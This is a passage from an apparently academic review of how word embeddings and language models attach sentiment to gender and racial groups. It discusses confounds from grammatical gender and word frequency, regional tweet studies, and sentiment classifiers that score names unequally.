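| Common Crawl, women | 0.1518 | 0.1454 | 0.0064 |
| Common Crawl, men | 0.1461 | 0.1383 | 0.0078 |

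In Wikipedia, the women's words are closer to the pleasant words than the men's are, by 0.0120, but they are also closer to the unpleasant words, by 0.0201. The net difference therefore favors men by 0.0081. It is significant at the 5% level, which is weak evidence in a study that tests dozens of languages. In Common Crawl, the difference shrinks to 0.0014 and is not significant. The cosines there are about 30% smaller overall, which is too little to explain a drop of more than 80%.

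The short sentiment list probably explains part of the disagreement with the large lexicons, since the lean toward women in Rozado's results nearly vanished with the same fifty words.

The gender words differ too. Rozado's poles were short lists of plain words such as *man* and *women*. The 216 words include *ovarian cancer*, *estranged wife*, *widow*, *mistress* and *witch*, and the unpleasant list contains *cancer*, *divorce* and *death*. These words are close because they share a topic, regardless of what the writers thought of women. The men's list includes *prostate cancer* and *estranged husband*, which cancels some of the effect, but it has nothing like *witch* or *dowry*, and it also includes *statesman* and two entries for *gentleman*.

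The training text also matters, because the same lists gave a gap almost six times as large in Wikipedia as in Common Crawl. Comparing both sets of gender words with both sentiment lists on the same vectors would show how much each choice contributes. For now, the English result is best read as a small lean toward men for these words in Wikipedia.

### How grammar can look like prejudice

DeFranza and colleagues suggest that gendered languages affect how people think. In *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders*, Young (2020) summarises their idea that calling objects masculine or feminine may keep reminding speakers of gender. If a culture already views men more favourably, each masculine noun could reinforce that view.

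*Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages* (Lewis and Lupyan, 2020) provides some support for a link between language and attitudes. In data from 656,636 people, gender associations in a language's text strongly predicted its speakers' implicit associations. The associations were also related to how much a language marks gender in job titles, as in *waiter* and *waitress*. These findings are correlational, and attitudes may shape the text as much as the reverse.

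A simpler possibility is that the vectors reflect grammar as well as attitudes. In Spanish, *luna* (moon) is feminine, so it appears with *la* and feminine adjectives, as do *madre* (mother) and *hija* (daughter). Training therefore moves all three vectors in a similar direction, even though *luna* doesn't refer to a woman or girl. FastText may strengthen the effect, because it builds vectors from spelling and many feminine words end in *-a*.

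Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that nouns of the same grammatical gender are closer together in word embeddings, and attributed this to grammatical agreement. McCurdy and Serbetci (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, found that this grammatical effect is larger than the gender bias linked to topics in Spanish, Dutch and German.

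A simplified calculation shows how this could produce a gap in sentiment. Suppose that grammar makes each masculine sentiment word closer to men's words than to women's by an amount $c$, and each feminine one closer to women's words by the same amount. Let $p_+$ be the share of masculine words among the pleasant words and $p_-$ their share among the unpleasant ones. Grammar then adds to men's advantage

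$$2c\,(p_+-p_-)$$

In an invented example where 15 of the 25 pleasant words and 10 of the 25 unpleasant words are masculine, and $c$ is 0.02, the false advantage is 0.008. That would be more than half of the 0.0137 difference between gendered and genderless languages in Common Crawl.

Related languages can share the error. For example, the word for *death*, one of the 25 unpleasant words, is feminine in Spanish, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. Adjectives are also a problem because dictionaries and translation programs usually give them in the masculine. The pleasant list has five adjectives (*loyal*, *gentle*, *honest*, *lucky* and *happy*), and the unpleasant list has two (*ugly* and *rotten*).

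The study's results for warmth and competence fit this explanation. DeFranza and colleagues repeated the analysis with 25 words for each, such as *friendly* and *capable*. In genderless languages, warm words lean slightly toward women on average, as the familiar stereotype predicts. In gendered languages, they lean toward men, by about 0.004 in Wikipedia and 0.012 in Common Crawl. A general preference for men could explain this, but nearly all the warm words are adjectives, and translating them into masculine forms would have the same effect. (The supplement gives identical regression figures for competence in the two corpora, evidently a copying error.)

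### Removing grammatical gender

Measuring social gender in these languages requires separating it from grammatical gender. Zhou, Shi and colleagues estimated one direction for each kind of gender and made the two perpendicular (*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, 2019). Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan developed this idea into a correction for fastText vectors (*Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, 2022).

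1. Collect 6,000 nouns for things, some masculine and some feminine, leaving out people and animals.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two genders apart from the vectors. The direction it relies on, $d_g$, represents grammatical gender.
3. Remove that direction from every word vector: $w'=w-(w\cdot d_g)\,d_g$.
4. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

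The removal has to be repeated because a new classifier still averaged 75% accuracy after the first round, compared with more than 96% for the first classifier. Accuracy took up to 15 rounds to fall to 50%.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan then ran two tests, each before and after the correction. The first measures how strongly men are associated with science and women with the humanities. The second measures how strongly a noun's grammatical gender associates it with words such as *mother* and *father*, using nouns with similar meanings but opposite genders, such as the Italian words for *molecule* and *atom*. All figures are WEAT effect sizes.

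| Language | Men and science: before | Men and science: after | Grammatical gender: before | Grammatical gender: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.43 | 1.82 | 0.40 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.55 | 0.30 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 0.35 | 1.79 | 0.58 |
| Polish | −0.26 | −0.07 | 1.85 | 1.34 |
| Spanish | −0.32 | 0.04 | 1.83 | 1.23 |

Before the correction, grammatical gender had as large an effect as flowers and insects had in English. In Polish and Spanish, it was strong enough to make science look feminine. The correction moved every science result toward the stereotype psychologists find in people, but only the German result was statistically significant afterwards. The correction worked much less well in Polish and Spanish, where grammatical gender still had a large effect.

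The correction does not seem to damage the rest of the vectors. Accuracy on analogies about families and capital cities stayed the same or improved slightly. ValNorm scores also stayed the same or rose, with the largest rise in Polish, from 0.66 to 0.71. But the gender tests covered science and careers, not pleasantness, so we don't yet know how much of the 45-language gap would remain after a similar correction to the same gender and sentiment words.

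Newer models have the same problem. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) tested contextual models for Spanish and French on about 6,000 nouns per language, placed in neutral template sentences and in sentences from Wikipedia. Subtracting the average embedding of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns gave a better grammatical gender direction than training a classifier. Removing this direction closed 93% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns, averaged over all settings, and preserved 82% of the gap between pairs such as *actor* and *actriz*.

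Their score favours the winning method, however, because it measures the distance between the average masculine and feminine nouns, and subtracting the averages removes almost exactly that distance. A classifier might still tell the nouns apart afterwards, as it did after one round in the static vectors.

### Politicians in seven languages

Another way to compare languages is to have a model describe people. Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, collected the names of about 250,000 politicians. They gave language models each name with a blank beside it and recorded the adjectives and verbs the models ranked as most likely. They reduced these words to their dictionary forms so that feminine endings would not reveal gender. They then labelled the 100 adjectives most strongly associated with each gender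 as positive, negative or neutral, using lexicons for each language.

The table shows the estimated shares for multilingual BERT, a small model released in 2018, calculated from the paper's statistical analysis.

| Language | Men: negative | Men: positive | Women: negative | Women: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0% | 40.1% | 32.7% | 34.7% |
| Chinese | 27.9% | 46.4% | 27.1% | 45.3% |
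| English | 40.1% | 18.5% | 30.2% | 24.7% |
| French | 33.4% | 32.4% | 38.9% | 31.2% |
| Hindi | 29.9% | 32.1% | 34.6% | 30.3% |
| Russian | 29.4% | 24.5% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Spanish | 27.9% | 48.2% | 29.4% | 41.3% |

In English, the words for men are more negative. In Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, the words for women are less favourable. Russian has slightly more words of both kinds for women, and Chinese shows no clear pattern. The paper isn't consistent about French, which it groups with English in one passage, but its figures put French with the languages that are harsher on women. (One French figure has a misplaced decimal point, corrected here so that the shares add up to 100%.)

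The results partly agree with the 45-language study. All five gendered languages in the table significantly favoured men in Common Crawl, and four of them do so here. Using dictionary forms reduces the influence of grammar but doesn't eliminate it, because grammatical agreement could still affect which words a model produces. The English result fits the large lexicons better than the Wikipedia vectors.

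Politicians are a special group. The English words associated with male politicians include *fascist* and *bolshevik*, which describe the politics of particular people, while *divorced*, *pregnant* and *beautiful* are typical of female politicians. The words a model associates with women can therefore be more positive but less related to their work.

Stańczak and colleagues also observe that male-associated words have low association scores and often apply to women too. Some of this follows from the numbers of men and women. One of their measures, pointwise mutual information, compares a gender's share of a word's uses with its share of all uses:

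$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid w)}{p(g)}$$

In English, about 82% of the politicians are men. A word used only for men therefore scores $\log(1/0.82)$, about 0.2, while a word used only for women scores about 1.7. *Capitalist* scores 0.2 for men and *blonde* scores 1.7 for women. Both are close to the maximum for their gender, so by this measure *capitalist* is at least as exclusive to men as *blonde* is to women.

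The study found no general tendency for larger models to be more biased, but its largest model has only 570 million parameters. In one English model family, ALBERT, the largest version produced about ten percentage points more negative words for men than the smallest did. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 newer models in 30 languages and found stronger gender stereotypes in larger ones. It measured stereotypes, such as women being beautiful and men being leaders, rather than sentiment, so both findings can be true. Xiao and Li object that *EuroGEST* also fails to separate grammatical from social gender.

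### Two centuries of English books

If the sentiment attached to a group depends so much on language and word lists, it might also change over time. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, tested this with vectors from 850 billion words of English books from 1800 to 1999. They covered 14 groups, including men, women, and rich, poor, Black and Irish people.

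For each decade, they measured how close each of about 600 personality traits was to a given group, then subtracted the trait's closeness to a comparison group. For example, women were the comparison group for men. They then averaged the valence of the ten traits with the largest differences, on a scale from −4 to 4.

The traits changed quickly, and on average only 34% of a group's top ten traits remained in the top ten the next decade. Their valence changed much less, with no significant trend for nine of the 14 groups. Of the others, the traits for fat, Native American, Asian and young people became less positive, while those for poor people became less negative. The top traits for Black people included different negative words in 1800 (*lonely* and *deceitful*) and 1950 (*untidy* and *devious*).

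Surveys suggest a greater decline in stereotyping than books do. In one study, 75% of Princeton students in 1933 chose *lazy* as typical of Black Americans, compared with 11% of those surveyed in the early 2000s. The difference may arise because people have become less willing to admit such views. Books may also lag behind opinion, since they take years to appear, are sometimes reprinted and often describe the past.

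Over the whole period, the top traits again average higher for men (1.75) than for women (1.15). The men's list includes *able*, *competent* and *honest*, and the women's includes *charming*, *gentle* and *helpless*. But these lists describe only the extremes. Across all the traits, the figures for men and women correlated at 0.74 in 1800 and 0.94 in 1990. By 1990, books associated the two groups with nearly the same traits to nearly the same degree, and the top ten came from the small differences that remained. The 1990 list for women includes *abusive*, which may well reflect writing about women who suffered abuse.

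The finding of stable valence also has limits, because an average of ten traits is noisy and a real but modest trend may not reach significance. The significant trend for poor people was 0.05 points a decade, or about one point over the whole period. A slower change could go undetected and still add up to more than the 0.6-point gap between men and women.

The valence ratings come from modern raters, who may not judge a word as readers did in 1800. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* (2024) addresses this with valence scores adjusted for each period. Average negativity towards the 58 stigmatised groups it covers again shows no meaningful trend between 1900 and 2000. Homeless people, for example, scored −0.10 in 1900, when their top traits included *heartless* and *disorderly*, and −0.11 in 1950, when they included *careless* and *cruel*.

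## How word frequency distorts sentiment scores for names

Some groups' names appear in text far more often than others'. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names occur in English Wikipedia and grouped the names by the race and gender of most people who have them. The median name occurred 28,455 times for white men, 21,857 for Black men, 5,968 for white women and 1,566 for Black women. If an embedding places rare words closer to unpleasant ones, Black women's names will get poor sentiment scores even if every sentence about these women is friendly.

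### Tweets from 214 metropolitan areas

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, tested whether a WEAT on local tweets could measure local prejudice. They took a random sample of Twitter from 2010 to 2014, assigned tweets to US metropolitan areas and left out retweets. In 214 of the 384 areas they had at least 500,000 tweets, for a total of 1.12 billion.

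Half a million tweets is too little text for a good embedding, so they trained in stages.

1. Take the same number of tweets from every area, about a million in all, and train a shared word2vec model on them.
2. Continue training a copy of this model on 500,000 tweets from one area.
3. Run the WEAT on the copy, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 tests.
4. Repeat with new samples, five times in all, and average the scores.

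They compared the scores with five measures of racial animus. The data on implicit and explicit bias came from visitors to a public website that offers the IAT, and the data on racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action came from surveys of white residents. The fifth measure was residential segregation. The table gives standardised regression coefficients for the WEAT score, where a higher score means Black names have less pleasant associations. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

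| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

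The standard controls are poverty, population, population density, education, the rural share of households and census division. All five associations remain significant with these controls, but none does after controlling for the share of all name mentions that are distinctively Black names.

The direction of three of the five relationships was already a reason to doubt the WEAT score. White residents express more resentment where the score shows less bias against Black names. The directions probably differ because the measures cover different people. The implicit and explicit averages include Black respondents, who presumably show less bias against Black people, so these averages will tend to be higher where few Black people live. The other two attitude measures cover only white people. Black names are also rarer in tweets from places where few Black people live, and the Black share of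 the population accounts for more than half the variance in the names' relative frequency. The WEAT score seems to have followed the Black share of the local population, which is related to different outcomes in different directions.

The arithmetic of such a control is simple. Let $r_{yw}$ be the correlation of the outcome with the WEAT score, $r_{yf}$ its correlation with name frequency, and $r_{wf}$ the correlation between the WEAT score and name frequency. The coefficient for the WEAT score after the control is

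$$\beta=\frac{r_{yw}-r_{yf}\,r_{wf}}{1-r_{wf}^2}$$

For implicit bias, $r_{yw}$ is 0.23. With hypothetical values of −0.32 for $r_{yf}$ and −0.60 for $r_{wf}$, the coefficient would fall to 0.06, as it does in the table.

Van Loon and colleagues overstate their result for segregation when they conclude that name frequency explains every one of the correlations. The segregation coefficient is −0.12 with any of the three sets of controls, and only its significance changes. Their training method may also have made frequency matter more than usual. If a name hardly occurs in an area's tweets, its vector barely moves in step 2, while the vectors of the common words around it do move.

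The regressions also concern only differences between areas. They standardise every variable, which removes the average, so they can't be used to determine whether Black names would still score worse if they were as common as white ones. They also can't rule out that prejudice makes people mention Black names less often. Showing that frequency itself affects the scores requires an experiment that changes the frequency and leaves the rest of the text alone.

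### How a rare name comes to look unpleasant

Van Loon and colleagues explain that pleasant words are more frequent than unpleasant ones, and that embeddings place words of similar frequency together. So a rare name ends up closer to the unpleasant words than a common name does.

The evidence for the first part depends on which words one counts. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, combined valence ratings in English, German and Spanish with word counts from a trillion words of web text. Valence correlated with the logarithm of frequency at 0.37, 0.33 and 0.40 respectively. But Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, found almost no such link among 10,222 common English words. The correlation between pleasantness and frequency rank was between −0.01 for books and −0.10 for Twitter. (Rank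 1 is the most frequent word, so a negative figure means that commoner words are more pleasant.)

Kloumann and colleagues took the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four corpora, which excludes rare words. Garcia and colleagues used lexicons that psychologists had compiled to cover the full range of valence, and these include many rarer words. Tests on names use lists like these, so the larger correlations that Garcia and colleagues found are more relevant. Any particular list of fifty words may still differ from both studies.

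In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia and trained embeddings on the result. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so every pair of words should have been about equally similar. Instead, frequent words were similar to one another, and the two directions along which the vectors varied most were both related to frequency. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of method and training settings.

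GloVe also makes rare words similar to one another when trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, probably in part because of its training procedure. In a corpus of 1.2 billion words, two words that occur 100 times each have roughly one chance in 6,000 of appearing within ten words of each other by accident. GloVe trains only on pairs that do appear together, so the few rare pairs that do so by chance seem strongly associated.

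A simplified model shows how the two parts combine. Suppose that every word vector is the sum of a meaning part and a frequency part,

$$v_w=m_w+\lambda_w f$$

where $f$ is a direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the meaning parts, and $\lambda_w$ is larger for more frequent words. Let $X$ be Black names, $Y$ white names, $A$ pleasant words and $B$ unpleasant words, and write $\bar\lambda$ for the average of $\lambda$ over a set. The numerator of the WEAT becomes

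$$(\bar m_X-\bar m_Y)\cdot(\bar m_A-\bar m_B)+(\bar\lambda_X-\bar\lambda_Y)(\bar\lambda_A-\bar\lambda_B)$$

The first term is what the test is meant to measure, and the second is the distortion. If, to use invented numbers again, the two groups' names average 0.1 and 0.3, and the pleasant and unpleasant words average 0.4 and 0.3, the distortion is −0.2 × 0.1, or −0.02. In the four-name example in the first section, a difference of 0.03 was enough to produce an effect size close to the maximum. The distortion disappears if the two groups' names are equally frequent, or if the pleasant words are as frequent as the unpleasant ones.

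Cosine similarity adds a separate problem because it divides by vector length, which varies with word frequency. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved this for skip-gram and GloVe under idealised conditions in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. Suppose a name's vector has length 4 and a dot product of 2 with both a pleasant and an unpleasant word, so the name is equally associated with both. If the pleasant word's vector has length 5 and the unpleasant word's has length 4, the cosines are 0.10 and 0.125, and the name looks slightly unpleasant. The cosines are equal only if the two words are equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that pairs such as *man* and *woman* roughly meet this condition in most corpora, but that lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not.

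### Changing how often *he* occurs

Valentini and colleagues also changed word frequencies directly. In Wikipedia, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times. They deleted sentences containing *he* at random until *he* occurred a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000, while *she* stayed above 3 million. Random deletion makes *he* rarer without changing the kinds of sentences it appears in. They trained new embeddings on each version of the corpus and measured how much closer 4,384 ordinary words were to *she* than to *he*.

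| Method | Words affected | Change as *he* became rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Frequent words only | Toward *she* |
| fastText | Words of every frequency | Toward *she*, until the average was female in every frequency range |
| GloVe | Frequent and rare words, in opposite directions | Frequent words toward *she*, rare words toward *he* |

The distortion was largest in GloVe. Once *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*. Results were much the same for *african* and *european*, and for *rich* and *poor*. When Valentini and colleagues made *she* rarer instead, the GloVe and skip-gram results were mirror images of the earlier ones. The fastText results were not, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

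The experiment shows that frequency alone can reverse a score. It doesn't show how large the error is in ordinary use, because it used only one word at each pole and changed frequencies by up to a thousandfold. It also didn't test the version of word2vec that van Loon and colleagues used, which predicts a word from its neighbours.

An earlier paper by the same group, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, uses the usual eight words for each gender. Frequent words leaned male in both the original and shuffled Wikipedia text, with both GloVe and skip-gram. The male lean of common words that Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues read as a "masculine default" is therefore at least partly an artefact of word frequency.

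### Counting neighbours instead

The same paper tests an alternative that needs no vectors. It is based on pointwise mutual information, which the study of politicians used in a different form. For a word $x$, with female words $A$ and male words $B$, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

where $P(x\mid A)$ is the share of the words near $A$ that are $x$. Suppose *brave* makes up 30 of 100,000 neighbours of the female words and 60 of 300,000 neighbours of the male words. The shares are 0.0003 and 0.0002, and the score is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. If someone deletes nine tenths of the male sentences at random, about 6 of 30,000 neighbours remain and the score stays the same.

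In the shuffled text, this measure had no clear relationship with frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. However, its scores for rare words vary widely, and it counts only words that occur near each other, so it misses similarities that embeddings pick up through shared contexts. Both weaknesses matter for names. A name that occurs 1,000 times has about 20,000 neighbours within ten words on either side, but only a handful of them may be among fifty pleasant and unpleasant words, so a larger lexicon would help.

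### Which earlier results are exposed

The comparison of European American and African American names is the most vulnerable to distortion from word frequency. In the 2017 tests, only African American names were dropped for being rare, so the remaining names in the two groups probably still differed in frequency. Rozado reused those names and computed correlations without adjusting for frequency. The comparison of young and old people's names is vulnerable in the same way.

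Word frequency can affect the sentiment scores of names without fully explaining them. Wolfe and Caliskan put each name at the end of the sentence "This person's name is" and extracted its contextual vectors from four early language models. They then correlated the non-white names' frequency in the training text with their pleasantness, which they measured using the two sentiment lists from the 2017 tests. A positive correlation means that rarer names score as less pleasant.

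| Sentiment list | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| 8 pleasant and 8 unpleasant words | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Later papers tend to cite the correlation of 0.49, but it disappears with the shorter list. Only two of the eight combinations have a clear positive correlation, and one has a negative correlation. The simplified model predicts roughly this pattern if the frequency gap between pleasant and unpleasant words varies across lists and corpora. The size of the distortion, and even its direction, therefore need to be checked for each combination.

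Word frequency is much less likely to explain why pleasant words lean toward women, at least for category words. In Wikipedia, *man* is about twice as common as *woman*, but *female* is more common than *male*, and *girl* is slightly more common than *boy*. Where the men's word is more common, the expected distortion would make men look more pleasant, which is the opposite of the observed lean.

Word frequency could have hidden a gender difference in the sentiment scores of first names. Men's names are more common than women's in most of the groups and corpora that Wolfe and Caliskan counted. Rozado's near-zero result for male and female names could therefore reflect a real lean toward women's names, offset by a frequency effect that favours men's. In the study of 45 languages, more frequent words for men could also have raised men's scores, but this wouldn't readily explain why gendered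 and genderless languages differ.

### Why agreement between lexicons doesn't help

Rozado's 17 lexicons gave similar results, including a negative lean for African American names. This is good evidence that the results aren't a fluke of one word list, but it isn't evidence against a frequency effect. The distortion depends on the frequency gap between positive and negative words, not on which words are in the lists. If positive words are more frequent in all 17 lexicons, the distortion has the same sign in all of them.

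Sentiment lexicons probably share a frequency imbalance. Garcia and colleagues found that positive words were more frequent than negative ones in three lexicons that separate research groups had built in three languages. Different lexicons can therefore agree on a name's score because they share this imbalance. Embedding models can also agree because of word frequency, since a name that is rare in news is usually rare on web pages too. A single lexicon with equally frequent positive and negative words would be more informative than another dozen without them.

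### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to compare words of similar frequency, which can be easy for gender words. In the Wikipedia counts from *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, the geometric mean frequency of the eight usual male words is about 3.1 times that of the female words. Most of the gap comes from *his*, which occurs 9.6 million times, and *hers*, which occurs 5,706 times. Without that pair, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

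Researchers can also match the sentiment words on frequency, as *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) does for large language models. It reports an early difference between positive and negative words in four model configurations, and the difference persists in the matched subsets. If no suitable words exist, Valentini and colleagues suggest duplicating documents at random before training until the two groups are balanced, although this is difficult with many words at once.

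A shuffled corpus provides a baseline when matching isn't possible.

1. Put the words of the training text in random order several times.
2. Train an embedding on each shuffled version with the original settings.
3. Compute the same sentiment score in each one.
4. Compare the real score with the average of the shuffled scores.

A score from real text that is close to the shuffled-text baseline deserves little trust. Subtracting the baseline is riskier and may remove too much, because frequency dominates the vectors more in shuffled text than in real text. The shuffling method also requires the training text, which users of ready-made vectors often don't have. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose using dot products with an axis instead of cosines, which requires no retraining. This avoids the problem of vector length but leaves in place any frequency information in the vectors' direction.

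The third option is to put frequency into the regression, as van Loon and colleagues did. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, did the same for five small language models that chose between two names to complete a sentence. They estimated the effects of race, age, gender and popularity together, measuring popularity by the number of American babies given the name, which is only a rough substitute for how often it occurs in training text. The coefficient for popularity was positive in all five models, from 0.03 to 0.58 in log-odds. The coefficient for whiter names was positive in three models and slightly negative in two, and was at most 0.19. Without popularity in the regression, some of its effect could have looked like a preference for white names.

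Controlling for sentiment can also change the apparent effect of word frequency much more for one question than for another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examines ten reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. When the prompt asked for the "best" thing, all ten gave frequent words significantly higher scores, but only two did once the words' sentiment was controlled for. When the prompt asked for the "worst" thing, seven models did so without the control and eight with it.

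Even carefully matched names can differ in how a language model splits them into pieces, called tokens. A common name may be one token while a rarer one is several. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 7,469 fairly common names against the vocabularies of 12 models. Of the names associated with white people, 47.2% were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. After adjustment for frequency, length and gender, the odds for Black-associated names were still 0.42 times those for white-associated names.

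Nayeem and Rafiei then built 200 pairs of names from the same racial and gender group, matched on frequency and length, with one single-token name and one split name in each pair. On average across three models, the single-token names were more strongly associated with promise, competence and trustworthiness, but also with clinical concern, so the effect isn't simply one of pleasantness. The frequency matching is imperfect because the name counts came from Florida voter records, and they could not observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text. *Emily* and *Emilee* might be equally common among voters in some county but differ a hundredfold on the web, in which case part of the difference between single-token and split names would be due to frequency.

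## Sentiment classifiers trained on word vectors

A sentiment classifier estimates how favourable a piece of text is. Companies use them to sort customer reviews and follow opinion on social media. A common way to build one is to train it on the vectors of words with known sentiment and then apply it to every other word, including names and nationalities that had no labels in the training data. If the vectors of some names are closer to those of unpleasant words, the classifier will tend to wrongly score those names as negative.

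### Scoring names that have no sentiment

In July 2017 Robyn Speer, a developer of the ConceptNet knowledge graph, published *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a working example whose components were all standard choices at the time.

1. Take the smaller set of GloVe vectors trained on web pages, one of the seven embeddings in Rozado's study.
2. Take the positive and negative words of the Opinion Lexicon and hold back 10% of them for testing.
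3. Train a logistic regression on the rest, which estimates the probability that a word is positive.
4. Score each word by its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of positive divided by the probability of negative.
5. Score a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

The classifier labelled 95% of the held-back words correctly. It also gave very different scores to neutral sentences.

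| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| This example is okay | 2.80 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |
| Meh, this example sucks | −1.18 |

The scores of *My name is Emily* and *My name is Shaniqua* differ by 2.70, but only one word in four changes, so the scores of the two names differ by about four times as much, or 10.8. *World-famous* and *fragile* are about as far apart, at 6.9 and −4.0. The scores are log-odds, so a gap of 10.8 means that the odds differ by a factor of nearly 50,000. The lexicon's lack of neutral words does not seem to explain such extreme scores, since adding 800 neutral examples made little difference.

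Speer then scored 153 first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim people. A name's group accounted for 21% of the variance in the scores. The white and Black names came from Caliskan and colleagues, so differences in word frequency could explain part of the result. The GloVe set also doesn't distinguish capital letters, so *Crystal*, *Frank* and *Ebony* share vectors with ordinary words.

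ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) responds to readers who objected that nobody builds serious classifiers this way. It discusses Perspective, Google's program for scoring how toxic a comment is, which gave higher toxicity scores to names such as *DeShawn*. Speer reports that Perspective's developers attributed this to how it handled words missing from its vocabulary, but the typical white American names were all in the vocabulary. Whatever the cause, comments that mentioned DeShawn got worse scores.

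### From a valence direction to a classifier

The classifier's log-odds for a word with vector $x$ are $\theta\cdot x+b$, where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. For two groups of names with average vectors $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, the average scores therefore differ by

$$\theta\cdot(\bar x-\bar y)$$

This is the numerator of the WEAT with $\theta$ in place of $\bar a-\bar b$, the difference between the average pleasant and unpleasant vectors. If the vectors of the positive and negative words follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights $\theta$ are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\bar a-\bar b)$. The classifier thus relies more on directions in which words with the same label vary little, so it and a WEAT can give conflicting results for a group even when they use the same sentiment words.

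A classifier can be highly accurate on held-out words and still give biased scores to names, because the held-out words come from the same lexicon as the training words. Names lie in a different part of the vector space, where the training data barely constrain the scores.

### The response in ConceptNet Numberbatch

Speer repeated the experiment with word2vec and with ConceptNet Numberbatch, which combines existing word vectors with information from the ConceptNet knowledge graph. The April 2017 release of Numberbatch was the first to include its bias-reduction step. The F-statistic in the table compares the variation between the four groups of names with the variation within them, and averages about 1 when there is no real difference between the groups. The last column is derived from the F-statistic, assuming each embedding has vectors for about the same number of names.

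| Embedding | Accuracy on held-back words | F-statistic | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 | 21% |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 | 24% |
| Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 | 7% |

Speer concludes that the problem became much smaller but did not disappear, and that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The second conclusion is plausible, since rating names as positive or negative doesn't help a classifier judge sentiment. But Numberbatch differs from GloVe in more than its bias-reduction step, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from that step. Training the classifier on Numberbatch vectors from before and after the step would measure its effect. ConceptNet's developers also use these name lists to check each new version, so Numberbatch may do better on them than on other names.

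### Relative Negative Sentiment Bias

The F-statistic needs many words per group, but there are only a few common words for a nationality or a religion. In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, Sweeney and Najafian (2019) proposed Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), a measure that needs only one word per group.

1. Train a logistic regression on the vectors of the Opinion Lexicon's words, as Speer did.
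2. Choose $t$ identity terms of one kind, such as nationalities, and get the classifier's probability $f(k_i)$ that each term $k_i$ is negative.
3. Divide each probability by the total, so that the results add up to 1: $p_i=f(k_i)/\sum_j f(k_j)$.
4. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence of these shares from equal shares:

$$\text{RNSB}=\sum_{i=1}^{t}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1/t}=\sum_{i=1}^{t}p_i\ln(t\,p_i)$$

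The divergence is zero if all the shares are equal and grows as they become more uneven. Suppose three terms have probabilities of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.40. These add up to 0.80, so the shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and

$$0.2\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.9+0.5\ln 1.5\approx-0.102-0.032+0.203=0.069$$

The score is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Its maximum is $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) for three terms and increases with more terms, so scores for lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

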